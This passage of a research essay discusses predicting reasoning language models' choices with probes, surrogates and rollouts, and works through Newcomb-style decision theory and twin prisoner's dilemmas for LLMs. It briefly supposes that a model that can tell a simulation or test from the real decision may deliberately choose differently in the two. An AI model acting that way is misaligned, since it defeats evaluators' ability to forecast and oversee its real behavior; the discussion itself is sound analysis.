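| Probe replaces one rollout and needs only 500 examples | 5 million | 9,000 | 556 |

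The third row only requires running the model on the 3,000 old prompts again to save its activations. A company that has deployed a model may already have logs of its rollouts, while an outsider has to pay to generate them.

The table's figures apply only if the probe is accurate enough to replace the rollouts and stays that way. When the developer updates the model, or users start sending different kinds of prompts, the probe may need new labels. Mendi and Bent's probe, for example, didn't generalize to complete conversations. A probe that lasts for only 1,000 predictions never saves the 30 million token-passes needed to set it up. A classifier that uses only the prompt text needs the same labels but no pass through the target, so the probe's 1,000 token-passes are justified only if it is more accurate than the classifier.

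### Smaller models as stand-ins

A predictor can also reduce computation by running a smaller model. *SSR* (2025), a paper on speeding up reasoning with a small draft model, estimates that the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B needs 21 to 24 times as much computation per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A complete 10,000-token rollout of the small model would then take as much computation as running the large one on 420 to 480 tokens, which is less than half of what the large model needs for a single pass over the prompt. This helps only if the small model tends to make the same choices as the large one.

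A small model can also read the large model's reasoning instead of replacing it. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, used this to decide when a reasoning model could stop. After each paragraph of reasoning, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and looked at the probabilities for the next token. They summarized these by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is 0 if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The entropy usually fell as the model reasoned and then leveled off at about the point where its answers stopped improving. Wang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a running estimate of the entropy's variance dropped below a threshold.

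Using entropy to decide when to stop reasoning saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on two sets of mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one extra token, while forcing a single answer took more than 50 times as long. A separate, smaller model can compute the entropy. Entropy from a 1.5-billion-parameter model could be used to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter one, and using a 4-billion-parameter model running locally saved at least a minute on each of three competition problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was solving.

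Low entropy shows that the large model has settled on an answer but not which one, so the predictor still needs a forced answer. The small model also needs the large model's reasoning text, which few companies publish in full, and it can't make a forecast before that reasoning exists. On many graduate-level science questions that the large model couldn't solve, the entropy never settled and the reasoning ran to its limit, so the main results for that test leave those questions out. Wang and colleagues claim no advantage for tool calls, which didn't seem to need reasoning. This fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that tool calls can be read from the prompt.

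### Predicting agents without running them

Someone who has records of many models may be able to predict a new model's behavior without any rollouts of it. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) had two models play ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and kept 500 runs containing 10,388 steps. They then measured the log-probability that each of 100 open models assigned to each recorded action. After subtracting a model's average log-probability, they used the resulting list of 10,388 numbers as its position on a map. Two models are close together if they assign relatively high probability to the same actions in the same situations.

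The researchers used the success rates of a model's neighbors on the map to predict how often it would succeed on new ALFWorld tasks. The predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from the model's size. Neighbors also tended to take similar sequences of actions, even when they came from different developers. The map was less useful on MiniWoB++, a set of tasks on web pages, where the best prediction from the map alone reached 0.56, compared with 0.64 for predictions from size.

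The distances on the map ranked pairs of models by similarity in nearly the right order, but as estimates of how far two models' behavior diverged, they were typically 7.5 times too large. The method also needs the probability a model gives to someone else's text, which many commercial services don't provide. The models in these tests picked each action directly, without writing out reasoning, so it is unclear how well the map would work for reasoning models. A success rate over 50 tasks is also not a forecast of one choice. The map may be most useful for finding an already tested model that could stand in for the new one.

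*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces a language model with two logistic regressions of six weights each. Its main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model plays each household and decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin collected 3,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model for $0.44, and 6,000 for $0.67, and fitted one regression for working and one for spending. Together, the two regressions can simulate a large population on a laptop.

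A surrogate fitted to decisions made with reasoning reproduced the economy's Phillips curve, the tendency for wages to rise faster when unemployment is low. Its correlation was −0.67, close to the published −0.62. Other models given the same reasoning prompt produced surrogates with correlations of −0.78 and −0.84, so the close match was partly luck. When Itkin fitted the surrogate to decisions made without reasoning, the correlation was −0.43 with one wording of the prompt and +0.04 with another, whereas with reasoning it was strongly negative under both. A surrogate therefore takes little compute to fit, but it has to learn from reasoned choices to predict them.

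Itkin also checked which results a surrogate could reproduce without learning anything. EconAgent reported a correlation of −0.92 between unemployment and output. When simulated households decided whether to work by flipping a coin, the correlation was −0.998, because the simulation computes output almost directly from the number of workers.

He finds that such surrogates work best when every agent reacts to the same signal, such as the inflation rate. Individual errors then average out, and the error in the group's behavior shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. If agents react to their own communities or neighbors, the error levels off or even grows. It can also level off if agents misread the signal independently and their response to it is strongly curved. This averaging doesn't help predict what a single agent will do.

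### Errors that feed back into later forecasts

A surrogate that predicts recorded decisions well may still do badly when it has to produce a whole sequence. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this on 9,455 published runs in which groups of 32 agents repeatedly updated an opinion after hearing from their neighbors. He compared surrogates when they predicted each agent's next opinion from the real previous ones, and when they started from the initial opinions and generated every later round themselves.

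The table shows one case, with a Llama model and subjective questions. Log loss measures errors on single recorded updates. Trajectory error is the average gap between the predicted and real mean opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. Lower is better for both.

| What the surrogate knows besides the agent's own opinions | Log loss | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
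| The average and the neighbors' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

In one case, which Itkin picked because the reversal was so clear, the surrogate that best predicted single updates was the worst at predicting where the group would go. Averaged over all the new questions, adding the neighbors' opinions improved both kinds of prediction, so the reversal isn't typical, but low error on single decisions doesn't rule it out.

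In the first test, the surrogate gets the true situation before every forecast, so a mistake doesn't affect later forecasts. In the second, a mistake becomes part of the next input. The same problem arises with a single agent that takes many actions. If a probe correctly predicts 95% of an agent's recorded actions and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting a whole 20-action sequence right. After the first error, it is also forecasting actions in a situation the agent never reached. A full rollout in the same environment can diverge too, but each step is still the model's own response to what has happened so far.

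### Paying to simulate another player

The cases so far assume that the predicted model's reasoning doesn't take the predictor into account. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action and the other player knows this is possible.

In the paper's main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Alice loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI before she decides. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

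| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then trusts only if the AI will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice couldn't simulate Bobble, it would defect against anyone who trusted it, so she would walk out and both would get nothing. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she could save $7,000 by trusting Bobble without simulating it, and Bobble would defect again. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, both have to randomize.

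1. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. If Alice trusts blindly with probability t, it earns 150t by defecting. These are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice simulates the other five times out of six.
2. If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice earns 25(1 − d) − 100d by trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 by simulating. These are equal when d = 7%.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If simulation costs c thousand dollars instead of 7, Bobble defects c% of the time and Alice gains an average of 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars, so she pays for simulation only if it costs less than $20,000. The game also still has an equilibrium in which Bobble mostly defects and Alice walks out without simulating.

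Halving the price to $3,500 halves Bobble's defections and raises Alice's average gain to about $20,600. But Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her simulation rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, and Bobble still earns $25,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, a low enough simulation cost makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can hurt one or both players. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the player who simulates. In another of their games, two partners would each earn 100 from a joint business, and the first partner protects the profits with a four-letter password. The second partner would gain 200 by stealing the money but would go to jail for a wrong guess, and so doesn't try. If simulating the first partner's choice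 of password costs little, theft becomes profitable. The first partner foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

These results assume that simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random draws. For a reasoning model, that requires the random seed and arithmetic that matches the model's own. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probabilities. In its trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if she trusts a robot that cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. If she pays to simulate the robot, she will trust it whenever it cooperates more than about 83% of the time, because she then makes money on average. The robot's owner has no reason to make it cooperate more often than that. But at 83% Alice only breaks even on trusting the robot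 and can't recover the cost of simulation, so she doesn't simulate it or trust it.

The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with less to gain and less to lose. The owner then has to offer about 88% cooperation to win her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to pay for simulation if it is cheap. So whether the choice distribution is worth buying can depend on what else the buyer could do with the information.

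### One choice or thousands

To predict one high-stakes choice adequately, running the model itself usually takes the least computation. A predictor with the seed and reproducible software needs only one rollout, which takes 10,000 token-passes in the example. Without them, it can do the 299 runs needed to be confident that a choice is more than 99% likely. Those runs take about 2.7 million token-passes, less than a tenth of the computation needed to train the probe, and would cost about $2.40 at the 90 cents per million tokens that Erdil reports for Llama 3 70B in 2024. If the AI in the trust game defected 1% of the time whatever Alice did, knowing the exact action in advance would be worth $1,000 to her on average, so computation would hardly be the obstacle. The obstacle could instead be getting access to the right model, or making the test realistic enough that the model can't tell it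 from the real decision.

For thousands of similar choices, a text classifier takes the least compute if it is accurate enough, followed by a probe. For 10,000 prompts like those in the example, training the probe and using it on all of them takes 40 million token-passes, while one rollout per prompt takes 100 million and ten take 910 million. A predictor could also use the probe on every prompt and run ten rollouts only on the 5% where its score is closest to the threshold. This adds 45 million token-passes, for a total of 85 million, which is still less than one rollout per prompt. It would miss cases where the probe is wrong but its score is far from the threshold, so some of the rollouts should go to prompts picked at random.

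## What the method of prediction implies for logical dependence

Two predictors can be equally accurate even if one does a hundred times as much computation as the other. Someone who only wants forecasts can use the one that does less computation. But the agent being predicted may need to know which predictor it faces, because some theories of rational choice give different advice depending on how the forecast comes to match the choice.

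### Three decision theories

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three theories under which an agent should pick the action with the highest expected payoff. The theories differ over what the agent should imagine changing when it considers an action.

- In causal decision theory, only the effects of the action change. The boxes in Newcomb's problem are already full or empty, so the agent takes both.
- In evidential decision theory, the agent treats the action as evidence and asks how good the news would be. Learning that it had taken one box would be good news, because the predictor had then probably filled it.
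- In functional decision theory, the agent asks what would follow if its decision function, the mapping from situations to choices that it is computing, had a different output. An accurate forecast would change along with the output, so the agent takes one box.

The smoking lesion problem separates the last two. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, because their decision doesn't affect whether they have the lesion.

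Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain how a predictor differs from a lesion. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, but anyone who sees one can infer the other, because both answers subjunctively depend on the same function, addition. In their view, a prediction and a choice are related in this way, while a lesion and a choice are related more like the colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

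The theory's inventors acknowledge a gap here. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it were different is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to answer such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven statements that may turn out to be contradictions, and that an agent only needs to handle narrow questions about its predictors.

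A reasoning model's choice also depends on random draws. Yudkowsky and Soares say the link between forecast and choice weakens but does not disappear if the agent is nondeterministic or the predictor's model of it is imperfect. How much it weakens depends on what the predictor runs.

### A predictor that reads the leaning

Suppose a predictor puts a probe on the model's state after the prompt, fills the opaque box if the reading favors one-boxing, and is right 90% of the time whichever choice the model makes. Conditioning on the choice gives

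- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent holds the reading fixed and takes both, for an extra $1,000.

The probe's 90% accuracy has to come from differences between prompts, because the probe reads the same state in every rollout of a given prompt. For example, the puzzle might come in a short and a long wording, each used half the time. The model one-boxes in 90% of rollouts on the short wording and 10% on the long one, and the probe forecasts the likelier choice for each.

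| Wording | Forecast | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Long | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over the rollouts that make each choice | | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Rollouts that end in one-boxing earn far more on average because most of them started from the short wording. But for either wording, rollouts that end in two-boxing earn exactly $1,000 more. An evidential agent that knew this table and recognized its wording would also take both boxes, since its choice would give it no further evidence about the forecast.

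To apply functional decision theory, we must first specify the model's decision function. If it is the function that the written reasoning computes, the probe took its reading before that computation began and did not perform it in some other way. Changing the output of the reasoning would then leave the reading unchanged, so taking both boxes gains $1,000. If the decision function is instead the disposition that produces both the reading and, usually, the reasoned choice, a different output would change them together. On the long wording, a disposition to one-box would have led to the box being filled, so one-boxing is the better choice.

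Flip rates are evidence about which description fits, but they can't settle it. Reasoning rarely changed the moral verdicts in Madur's study, so one could say that it mostly repeated what a single pass had already computed, like a second calculator. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, GPT-OSS-20B's immediate answer and reasoned choice often differed, so there the two look like different functions. But a high match rate would also be compatible with the lesion story. A probe detects a state that helps produce the choice, and a doctor could predict people's smoking in the same way by scanning them for the lesion. The difference, if there is one, is that the model's own processing of the problem produces the state that the probe detects.

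Two people can agree on every activation and payoff and still disagree about what the model should do, because they differ on what counts as part of the decision.

### A predictor that runs its own rollout

Suppose the predictor runs the model once on the same prompt, with separate random draws, and fills the box if the model takes one box in that run. Let p be the probability that the model one-boxes. The simulated and actual choices can combine in four ways.

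| Predictor's run | Real run | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | (1 − p)p | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

Multiplying and adding gives an expected payoff of

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Aaronson derives the same formula to show that a player can't escape the puzzle by flipping a coin. The expected payoff is $500,500 for a model that one-boxes half the time and $800,200 for one that does so 80% of the time. Each additional percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990, so always one-boxing (p = 1) is best.

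The causal argument for taking both boxes still applies. Once p is fixed, the box is full with probability p however the real run turns out, so the real run would gain $1,000 by taking both. Evidential decision theory agrees if the agent knows p, because the independent draws in one run give no evidence about those in the other, though an agent that is still deciding would rarely know its own p. At p = 80%, the forecast is right in 80% of the runs that take one box and in only 20% of those that take both. The advice to one-box comes from treating p itself as what the agent decides.

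A single rollout can't strictly determine p, which is a property of all the rollouts together. But if it reaches its conclusion by an argument that nearly every other rollout would also find, the predictor's run probably found that argument too, much as the second calculator finds 7336. If the model instead one-boxes because an unusual word at token 50 led it to reason in a strange way, the predictor's run probably reasoned differently. Two rollouts of one model on one prompt can therefore differ in how closely they are tied to the same forecast. If the predictor reproduces the exact rollout, the case is as similar to that of the two calculators as is possible with a language model.

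The model's best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its runs. Suppose the predictor runs the model often enough to tell 51% from 50%, and fills the box whenever one-boxing is the more common choice. The best probability p of one-boxing is then just above a half. At 51%, the box is always full and the model expects $1,000,490. A better estimate of the choice distribution, used with a simple cutoff, therefore makes always one-boxing slightly worse than one-boxing 51% of the time. The robot owner in Kovařík and colleagues' trust game had the same incentive to offer only as much cooperation as the threshold required.

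### Predictors that use only correlates

Soares thinks that little has to match between predictor and agent. A predictor who could never guess what picture a person will draw may easily work out whether that person will one-box, because the choice of boxes comes from a short piece of reasoning. Anyone who reasons correctly about that piece is, in the relevant sense, running it. In their paper, Soares and Yudkowsky describe the agent as having a kind of twin inside the predictor's mind.

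If this is right, a predictor of a reasoning model may need to simulate far less than a rollout. Nine thousand tokens of reasoning might reduce to a two-line comparison of expected payoffs, and another model that works through those two lines would be computing the same thing.

The philosopher Will MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most possible predictors don't run the player's algorithm. Besides the one who knows only whether the player is Scottish or English, he describes one who knows how the player acted in the past, and one who paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the player's favorite color and that the player will find the box hard to leave behind. Each could still beat chance, so the theory would again seem to recommend taking both boxes.

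Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, suggested accepting that result. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation. I think this is partly an objection to the intuition rather than to the theory, because someone who learned that the forecast was based on a passport might well take both boxes. Still, MacAskill is right that the theory's inventors introduced the puzzle without telling the player how the predictor works, and expected a single answer.

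*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) defends the change of verdict in detail. In its version of the theory, the agent looks for a mapping between its choices and the predictor's outputs that it can verify and benefit from. If it finds none, it falls back on causal decision theory.

| Predictor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Both boxes | No decision changes the player's nationality |
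| A perceptive person with good instincts | Usually both boxes | The player can't easily signal "one box, but only if you can tell" |
| Runs a full simulation | One box | The simulation chooses as the player does |
| Runs a full simulation of a player who can detect it | One box if simulated, both if real | The player can get the million and the thousand |

The last row describes a practical problem for anyone who forecasts a model's choice by running it. If the model can tell a test from the real decision, it can deliberately choose differently in the two.

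MacAskill's example of past behavior is harder to classify when the agent is a language model than when it is a person. A classifier that takes only the prompt text as input runs no part of the model. But if its builders trained it on that model's earlier choices, it learned from outputs of the same weights on similar inputs. If the model's function had favored one-boxing on such prompts, those outputs would have been different, and so would the forecast. A classifier trained on *other* models' choices has no such connection, and its forecast is closer to one based on nationality. For logical dependence, which model's choices the classifier was trained on can matter more than whether the predictor read any activations.

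MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory's advice must change abruptly at some point. If a physical process that both makes a player likely to one-box and fills the box were gradually made more like an agent making a prediction, a tiny change would eventually switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Methods of predicting a reasoning model form a series of this kind: a probe after the prompt, a forced answer after 10% of the reasoning, another after 20%, and so on up to a full rollout.

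The jump looks less odd if dependence comes in degrees. Let λ be the probability that the forecast would have followed a change in the function's output. One-boxing then raises the chance of a full box by λ and costs $1,000, so it pays whenever

λ × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or λ above 0.1%. The advice still switches at that point, but the two options are worth the same there, as they are at any break-even point. With these stakes, even a very loose link is enough. The calculation doesn't say how to find λ, however, and an accuracy figure alone won't do it. The 90% predictor makes a full box 80 percentage points likelier after one choice than after the other, and how much of that gap counts toward λ is exactly what people dispute.

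MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor runs the player's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and omits it where ours has one. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". Nothing in the hardware settles which it means, so whether a predictor runs the player's algorithm would depend on how someone chooses to read the predictor's outputs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that an agent needs only a consistent relabeling between the two machines, whatever the symbols were meant to express.

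That works well for the calculators. It helps less with a probe, because the labels there are clear and we are unsure whether the score computes the choice or detects something that comes before it.

### The player who may be the simulation

Causal decision theorists have their own way to justify taking one box, which is attractive because their theory otherwise handles forecasts of the agent itself badly. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a hypothetical predictor that makes a forecast before the choice, repeats it afterward, and then looks at the choice. A causal agent expects the two forecasts to agree, but when it weighs its options it can't treat them as depending on its choice, however often it has seen both match that choice.

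Aaronson's solution starts from his argument that reliable prediction is "you-complete", meaning that the predictor must run something amounting to a copy of the player. The copy has the same thoughts as the original, including any thoughts about being the original, so a player facing the boxes can't know whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, it chooses before the predictor fills the box, and its choice causes the result in the ordinary way. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* notes that this requires no backward causation or subjunctive dependence.

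The sum is simple if the player cares about the real player's money and gives each possibility a 50% chance.

- If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, which is worth $1,000,000.
- If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000.
- On balance one-boxing gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The chance of being the simulation only has to exceed 1 in 1,001. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a June 2026 attack on the theory, reports that many functional decision theorists also make this argument, although it doesn't depend on their theory.

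The argument depends on what the player wants. A simulated player that expects to be switched off and cares only about its own winnings has no reason to help the real player. Aaronson avoids this problem by stipulating that the goal, even inside the simulation, is to maximize the real player's earnings. The argument also requires the simulation to be indistinguishable from the real situation in every respect that could influence the choice.

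A rollout meets that second condition if the predictor uses the same prompt. The model in the predictor's run reads the same description of the boxes and writes the same kind of reasoning, and nothing in the text indicates that the money isn't real. A reasoning model 3,000 tokens into such a text could be in either run.

A probe on the state after the prompt reads a pass that ends before the model writes anything, so a model that can see even one token of its own reasoning can infer that it isn't in that pass. Similarly, if a predictor cuts the reasoning off at 500 tokens and forces an answer, a model at token 501 can infer that it isn't in the predictor's simulation. If the model decides during its written reasoning, the computation the probe uses doesn't include any stage at which the model could be deciding. Someone who thinks the decision happens in the first pass can still argue that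 this pass occurs twice, once for the prediction and once for the actual choice, but on that view the model has finished deciding before it can reason about simulations.

A model's choice in Newcomb's problem can influence the probe only by becoming part of its training data. The probe's builders had to collect complete rollouts to train it, and the model might be producing one of those. Its choice would then be one label among hundreds or thousands and would slightly shift later forecasts. This matters to a causal agent only if the training prompts included Newcomb's problem and the agent cares about what happens in later runs.

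A commenter on Aaronson's 2005 post pointed out that if his solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a player had heard of it and accepted it. Everyone would then predictably take one box, and taking both would look tempting again. Language models learn from text that includes decades of argument about this puzzle, so a predictor might anticipate a model's choice well just by knowing which side the model tends to take.

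### When the reasoner can work out the forecast

So far the predictor has known more about the agent than the agent knows about the predictor. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev posted a problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power. The agent can work out what the predictor concluded, and because the boxes are now fixed, it takes both whatever the prediction was. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent that couldn't work out the prediction might have gotten $1 million.

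*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes this by having both parties search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. The agent looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

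In the version that ends well, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, but only the agent's proofs are limited in length.

1. The agent proves that the predictor will forecast one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes.
2. It therefore finds no proof that any action yields $1,001,000, provided that ZFC is consistent.
3. It does find a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box.
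4. The agent's search is finite, so the predictor can trace it to the end, forecasts one box and fills it.

Swapping the axioms and the limit gives the version that ends badly.

1. The agent traces the predictor's whole search and learns how it ended.
2. If the box is full, taking both provably yields $1,001,000, the first amount on the agent's list. If it is empty, the best amount the agent can prove is $1,000, again by taking both.
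3. So the agent takes both boxes in either case.
4. The predictor can prove this, and leaves the box empty.

The agent that does well knows that the forecast is accurate without learning what it is, while the other agent learns the forecast and then treats it as settled. A commenter on the post points out that the second agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent therefore has no proof that the forecast is trustworthy, and one could argue that it is right to take both boxes.

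A reasoning model can't trace a probe's computation because it doesn't see its own activations, but it can guess the probe's output from its own first reaction. It might write, "My first reaction was to take one box, the probe will have picked that up, so the million is there and I should take both." The payoff depends on how the predictor was built. If the predictor uses the model's immediate answer, this reasoning works every time and earns $1,001,000. If the predictor is a probe trained on how the model's rollouts end, its training data will include many rollouts that leaned toward one box and ended with two. The probe will learn to predict two-boxing, and the model will get $1,000, less than if it routinely acted on its first reaction.

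Several replies start from the idea that an agent that has computed the forecast is in much the same position as one that can see the money. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects that the player, on seeing both full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes. A functional agent takes only the second, even when it can see the million, because players who would take both almost always find that box empty. On this view, more computing power does no harm as long as the agent doesn't treat what it learns as a reason to change its answer.

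That is hard to arrange in an agent that decides one action at a time using everything it knows. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of their theory that chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, instead of a single action. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of posts on the problem, lists Demski's "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems". In policy selection, the agent pauses early in its thinking, before it knows the forecast, and picks a rule for using whatever it works out later. At that point, "take one box regardless" looks better than "take both once I know the forecast", because a weak predictor can follow the early reasoning as well as the agent can. The agent then continues thinking but keeps to the rule.

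An agent that settles on its rule too early may pick a bad one because it hasn't thought enough, and one that waits too long has already learned the forecast. The agent also has to settle on the rule early enough for the predictor to detect it. Doing so in the first paragraph of written reasoning is early enough for a predictor that forces an answer after 20% of the text, but too late for a probe on the state after the prompt, which can detect only a rule that training or the prompt has already put there. So when the predictor is a probe, the developer may be the one who can choose the rule, rather than the model in the middle of its reasoning.

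### Cooperation between models told that they are similar

Language models may encounter the prisoner's dilemma against a twin more often than the closely related Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and its psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because its choice can't affect the twin, while evidential and functional agents cooperate.

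In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to information of this kind. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They sampled each decision ten times.

Every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when similarity was not mentioned. Six models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of samples when the score was 80%, then fell to zero as the score approached 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

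The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly pursuing their own payoff. It mentioned maximizing individual utility in all scenarios but mostly did not mention the players' total payoff. Arguments of the form "someone who thinks like me will decide like me" became more common with higher scores and appeared in up to 96% of the texts. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and calculated an expected payoff from it. GPT-5.4 mini tended to argue like a causal decision theorist, reasoning that the other player decides separately, so defecting is better whatever the score.

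Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept from the first kind of reasoning. If a player switches strategy, each other player switches in the same way with probability b and otherwise stays put. A shared strategy is stable if nobody gains by switching on those terms. With b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1, the case of exact copies, only the best shared strategy survives. In the twins' dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects

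b × $1,000 + (1 − b) × $1,001,000

which is no better than $1,000,000 once b reaches 0.1%, the same break-even point as for λ. More modest stakes demand more similarity. If mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation 0, then b has to be at least 50%.

These results are useful evidence about how models reason, but much weaker evidence about logical dependence, because the models responded to a number and not to any real connection between the players. In the first experiments, the number measured nothing. When Kundu and colleagues based it on benchmarks covering topics from moral dilemmas to science, the choice of benchmark made little or no difference to cooperation, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models asked to judge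 similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning systematically concluded that the two were very similar.

Even an accurate agreement score would not show whether two models' choices are logically dependent. Two models may agree on 95% of benchmark questions because they share an algorithm, or because both know the right answers. The rate of agreement is enough for an evidential agent, provided that it carries over to the game. A functional agent needs to know whether the other model's conclusion would differ if its own did, and the rate of agreement doesn't establish that.

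Kundu and colleagues point to two related studies that come somewhat closer. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and cooperation depended more on that expectation of shared reasoning than on whether the players were the same model. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) gave agents no score and let them infer similarity from a history of interactions. These agents at least have evidence about the other player's choices, of the kind MacAskill's predictor has about a player whose past behavior it knows. Like the predictor, they remain uncertain about what the recorded choices depend on.
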